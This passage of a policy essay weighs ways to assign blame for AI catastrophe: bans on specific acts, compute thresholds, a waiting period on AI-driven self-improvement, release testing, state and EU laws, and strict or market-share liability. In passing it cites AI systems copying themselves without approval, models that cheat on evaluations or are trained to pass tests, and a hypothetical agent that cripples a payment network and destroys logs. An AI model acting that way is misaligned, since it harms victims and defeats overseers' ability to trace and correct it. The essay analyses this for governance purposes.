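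Two differences should make an AI ban easier than the nuclear ban. First, superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody has to give it up, whereas nuclear-armed states would have to dismantle weapons their defence has relied on for generations. Second, some countries without frontier AI companies control supplies that those companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Members of a treaty could restrict those supplies, though at a large cost to themselves. The members of the nuclear ban have little that the nuclear powers need for their weapons.

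### How blaming a rival can speed up the race

Campaigners in Washington who describe China as the villain will find many American politicians willing to listen, but the same accusation also supports the policy they oppose. If China is reckless and would abuse superintelligence, an American voter can reasonably conclude that America should build it first. In the race model described earlier, teams take less care over safety the more they mind a rival's success, so a campaign that increases hostility could also increase the danger.

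In the late 1950s, for example, John F. Kennedy and other American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles ready to fire. The United States still went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Other pressures also drove that programme, but fear of a Soviet lead had helped win support for it.

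Campaigners can reply that they need not single out one state. In a Chinese-language interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect says that China and the United States must agree on what neither will do, because other countries have little reason to slow down if one power refuses any limit. He would begin with shared monitoring of incidents. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* treats the race as the problem and accuses neither government. It goes further than Miailhe by proposing a negotiated cap on new data centres, with inspections modelled on those for nuclear sites.

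A large movement has tried this before. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched for disarmament in New York in 1982, and the next year the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a freeze. Although the movement named both sides, President Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating it. The freeze never became policy. Reagan did pursue serious arms control in his second term, but historians disagree about whether the marchers or the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, deserve more credit.

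Blaming "the race" also brings back the original difficulty, because a race can't be shamed or bound by a treaty. Blaming both governments keeps two identifiable actors that can each make a specific decision. The blame need not be equal. The climate court accepted that states share a duty but bear different amounts of it, according to their contribution and capability. By that standard, the United States would bear more for now, because it has most of the computing power and the leading companies.

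Terman's work suggests dividing the task so that people mainly criticise their own government or a friendly one. American campaigners can tell their representatives that the US lead over China is long enough for the US to offer a short pause, and can press them to make the offer in public. Chinese citizens have no comparable freedom to organise against their government, so pressure in Beijing would have to come largely from scientists and officials, who have some room to apply it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote in December that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

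## Banning an act instead of blaming an actor

Campaigners who can't find a culprit for a future catastrophe could try to create one in advance. If they persuade governments to forbid a particular act, anyone who later does it can be blamed for breaking the rule. The landmine ban and the ozone treaty both produced culprits in this way. The argument for doing the same with AI has four premises.

1. Someone who knowingly breaks a fair and public rule without a good excuse is to blame for that, even if no harm follows.
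2. An AI catastrophe would depend on some act that a rule can describe in advance.
3. Outsiders can tell whether somebody has done it.
4. The states where it could happen will forbid it and enforce the ban.

The first premise is the least controversial, since most people blame a drunk driver even if he gets home safely. A rule also makes several of the conditions for a culprit easier to meet. It specifies the act, and once it is published, most claims of ignorance are no longer credible. If rivals have to obey it too, the need to keep up with them is a much weaker excuse. The accuser no longer has to show that the act contributed to any harm.

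The fourth premise depends on governments that have so far been reluctant. But it matters only if the second and third premises are true of the same act. That is the hardest part of the argument, because the steps in AI development that are easiest to check are often not dangerous in themselves, and the dangerous ones are hard to define.

### What people have proposed to forbid

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but it left the choice to governments. No such agreement had appeared by early December 2026. A general who handed a launch system to an AI would be breaking the first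 rule, but the second could be broken by the AI system itself. To avoid another responsibility gap, a rule against self-copying has to specify which human must prevent it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published a month later, called for a ban on one act, developing superintelligence, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They could agree partly because the statement accuses nobody and leaves out how a ban would work.

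In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it and whatever their intentions. Their case for a ban therefore doesn't depend on blaming anyone. They want powerful chips kept in places that an international authority monitors, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside that system. They admit that nobody knows the right limit, and choose a low one for safety. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

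Amodei's proposals are milder. In June 2026 Amodei had written that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his call for compulsory tests. In November he outlined a federal law with five principles:

1. a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents;
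2. compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a model;
3. outside evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee;
4. a speed limit on using AI to improve AI;
5. a block on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The first three mostly set out what a company must do, and the last two set out what it must not do. Amodei does not want to forbid superintelligence. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first and that safe AI is possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than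 the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with Beijing.

The five principles outline a law that nobody has passed. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in Congress has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may pass a bill, but the White House may not welcome it.

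On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that a company should have under the accord. The company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should see that the company fixes any problems.

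These layers could reduce the problem of many hands, because after an incident it would be clear which team and which directors were responsible for preventing it. But the accord doesn't ban any kind of model or create any legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Activists can still treat the signatures as a promise, as PauseAI did with Google's promise in Seoul, though a weak audit would be harder to prove than a missing report.

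### Looking for a clear and checkable act

| Forbidden act | Who could break the rule | How a breach would show | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a computing threshold | Companies and governments with very large data centres | Chip sales, electricity use, cloud records, staff reports | Use more efficient methods, split the work between sites, or improve the model after training |
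| Letting AI build its successors without limits | Frontier companies, mostly in private | Computer logs, if inspectors can read them | Call the work safety research, or make many small upgrades |
| Releasing a model that fails a test | Anyone who releases a model | A public release and a test result on file | Train the model to pass, choose an easy test, or use the model only in-house |
| Building superintelligence | At first, probably a few companies and states | Perhaps only when it exists | Deny that the system is superintelligent |

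Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, might do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training this model would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, so the training would be hard to hide from a power company.

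The number goes out of date quickly, however. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the same model two years later with an eighth of the operations, far below the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would catch more harmless projects each time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), a comparison of ways to slow AI down, Leicht writes that limits on computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also "fairly easy to game".

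A rule against AI building its successors would target the danger more directly but is harder to define. Amodei points out that companies have for years used models for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would then build the next, without any human understanding the process. Companies are already somewhere in between. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models, and that Anthropic says AI is speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold for a dramatic effect.

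Amodei would require a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. A company that finished such a model on 1 March and used it to make the next one more capable on 20 March would break the rule, and an inspector could find both dates in the company's computer logs.

Anthropic has begun a voluntary version that lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. The wording matters as much as the length. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise not to apply the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". But a technique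 that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a company could honestly describe either as its aim.

A clear rule may also achieve little. Lifland estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If models reached a dangerous level after six more generations, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

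The third candidate, releasing a model that has failed a test, lets an accuser point to a named model, a date and a result. Regulators treat new medicines similarly. But a test can only rule out failures that are common enough to appear in it. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 1,000. Showing the same for one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the model would have to behave in the test as it does in ordinary use. A ban on release would also not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI was using the models internally. Amodei's version also covers training and internal use. Lifland thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable with the present science of risk, but would still trust the government with them more than the companies.

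Most campaigners want to stop the building of superintelligence, the only one of the four acts that an ordinary listener would recognise as the danger itself. But nobody may be able to prove a breach until the system exists, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would then kill everyone, so no one could hold its builder responsible. An enforceable ban therefore has to forbid earlier steps, which means restricting chips, research or tests.

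The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Clear acts exist, but each is a substitute for what people fear. Drunk-driving laws have the same weakness. Most American states set the limit at 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood, although nobody thinks a driver at 0.081 is much worse than one at 0.079. Exceeding the limit carries a stigma because campaigners, notably Mothers Against Drunk Driving from 1980, taught people to condemn drunk driving. The police use the number only to decide when to make an arrest. AI campaigners could ask the public to condemn building superintelligence before anyone can control it, and let regulators enforce that with a computing threshold and a waiting period. Their task would be harder, because drunk drivers killed thousands of people every year and no training run has yet caused a comparable disaster.

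The details need to be worked out before the public is convinced. Leicht expects politicians to want a slowdown soon. If nobody has designed a good method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as banning new models or shutting down one or two laboratories.

### Laws that name a responsible developer

Three existing laws already use computing thresholds, though mainly to decide who must answer for a model.

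| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Whoever trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. | Large frontier developers, on nearly the same definition | Whoever puts a general-purpose model on the EU market under its own name. Above 10²⁵ operations the law presumes a "systemic risk". |
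| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
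| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines for model providers since August 2026 |

These laws decide in advance who is responsible, which lawyers would otherwise argue about after a disaster. Under European guidelines, for example, a small firm that adapts a large company's model becomes the responsible provider of the new version only if it used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The large company can't avoid its duties for the original model by blaming its customers.

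None of the three laws forbids training a more powerful model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's and removed that ban. The American laws mostly punish concealment, such as failing to report an incident or making a false statement about risks. A campaign could prove concealment more easily than recklessness, though a fine of a million dollars means little to a frontier company.

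Some Republicans want Congress to override the state laws. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

### Liability without fault or a single cause

Courts can also decide in advance who will pay, without deciding who is to blame. Strict liability, for example, makes even a careful actor pay, and Krook wants it for some harms by AI agents. English judges established a version in the 1860s, after water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and stay risky even when everyone is careful. Training a frontier model might fit that description, although courts have not usually treated software this way.

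European law is moving in a similar direction for ordinary products. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. This means a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. The victim must still show a defect, but a judge may presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to show who caused the harm. Market-share liability relaxes that requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell had developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't tell whose pills her mother took. The Supreme Court of California ruled that if she sued companies that together held a substantial share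 of the market, each would pay damages in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. She still had to show that the drug was defective or its makers careless.

Suppose three companies rent out AI agents and hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. One of the agents cripples a payment network, causing a loss of $10 billion, and destroys the logs that would show which company it came from. The table shows what each company finally pays, in billions of dollars.

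| Rule and circumstances | Company A (50%) | Company B (30%) | Company C (20%) | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault: nobody can show whose agent it was | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault: new evidence proves that B's agent did it and B was careless | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Market share: all three can pay | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Market share: B is bankrupt | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Joint: all three can pay | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
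| Joint: B is bankrupt | 7.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 10 |

Joint liability works here as it did for the broken bottle. The table assumes that the companies divide the bill by market share and that A and C split the bankrupt company's portion the same way. Courts usually reserve joint liability for defendants who each contributed to the loss or acted together, so it would be a better fit if the three companies' agents had crippled the network together than if only one company were guilty.

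The comparison with DES is weakest in assuming that the products are alike. Every maker's pills were equally dangerous, but Gray Swan found that leading AI models differ enormously in how often they cheat. If A is both the largest company and the most careful, dividing damages by market share would make it pay the most for another company's carelessness. A court could weight the shares by measured risk. If B's agents were twice as likely as A's to cause such an accident and C's five times as likely, A would pay $2.4 billion, B $2.9 billion and C $4.8 billion. But the court would need reliable measurements, and it would have to decide whether "share" means customers, revenue or hours of use.

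The American law professor Gabriel Weil made the fullest case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks ordinary negligence law is too narrow because courts look for a specific precaution that the company should have taken. If nobody yet knows how to make a system safe, there may be no such precaution, and the company could win its case even though the reasonable decision was not to build the system. Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm regardless, which would give it a reason to consider not building.

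Amodei disagrees. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says AI companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault. He adds that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which is a concession, since companies often ask for that protection. But under his rule, victims bear the loss if a careful company's system causes serious harm.

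One advantage of fault-based liability for a norm campaign is that losing a case carries disgrace. A company that pays under strict liability can call the payment a cost of doing business. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who picked up their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were buying extra time, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. AI companies face far larger sums and might react differently, but campaigners who want a practice to be seen as wrong should be wary of putting a price on it.

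### When nobody could pay

A company whose system kills everyone will never pay damages, so liability for extinction is no deterrent, however strict it is. Liability's deterrent effect is also limited for much smaller disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Weil would make companies pay for catastrophic risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Suppose a type of system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a one-in-twenty chance of causing a limited accident first. If courts would add $2 billion in punitive damages on top of compensation for that accident, the company's expected punitive damages are also $100 million, which gives it a reason to take the larger danger into account. Weil would allow these damages without proof of malice or recklessness.

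One obstacle is the constitutional limit on punitive damages. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, so if the limited accident did $50 million of damage, a court could probably add less than $500 million. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands. Somebody also has to sue, and Hugging Face did not go to court over the July attack, which was the kind of warning that Weil has in mind. The most dangerous systems might give no such warning.

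Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, which would make them pay for the risk before any accident and give insurers a reason to inspect them. American nuclear operators already have to buy such insurance. Their policies and a shared fund cover about $16 billion per accident, and Congress decides what happens above that. But if the worst AI losses are uninsurable, as Anthropic has warned its investors, a law requiring coverage for the full loss would amount to a ban on frontier development. If the law required less coverage, the public would bear the remaining losses without having agreed to do so.

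For harms on that scale, regulators have to penalise the forbidden act itself, before a catastrophe that might leave no one to enforce the penalty. They could close a data centre that exceeds its computing limit, or prosecute an executive who hides a failed test, without waiting for a disaster or proving that the model would have caused one.
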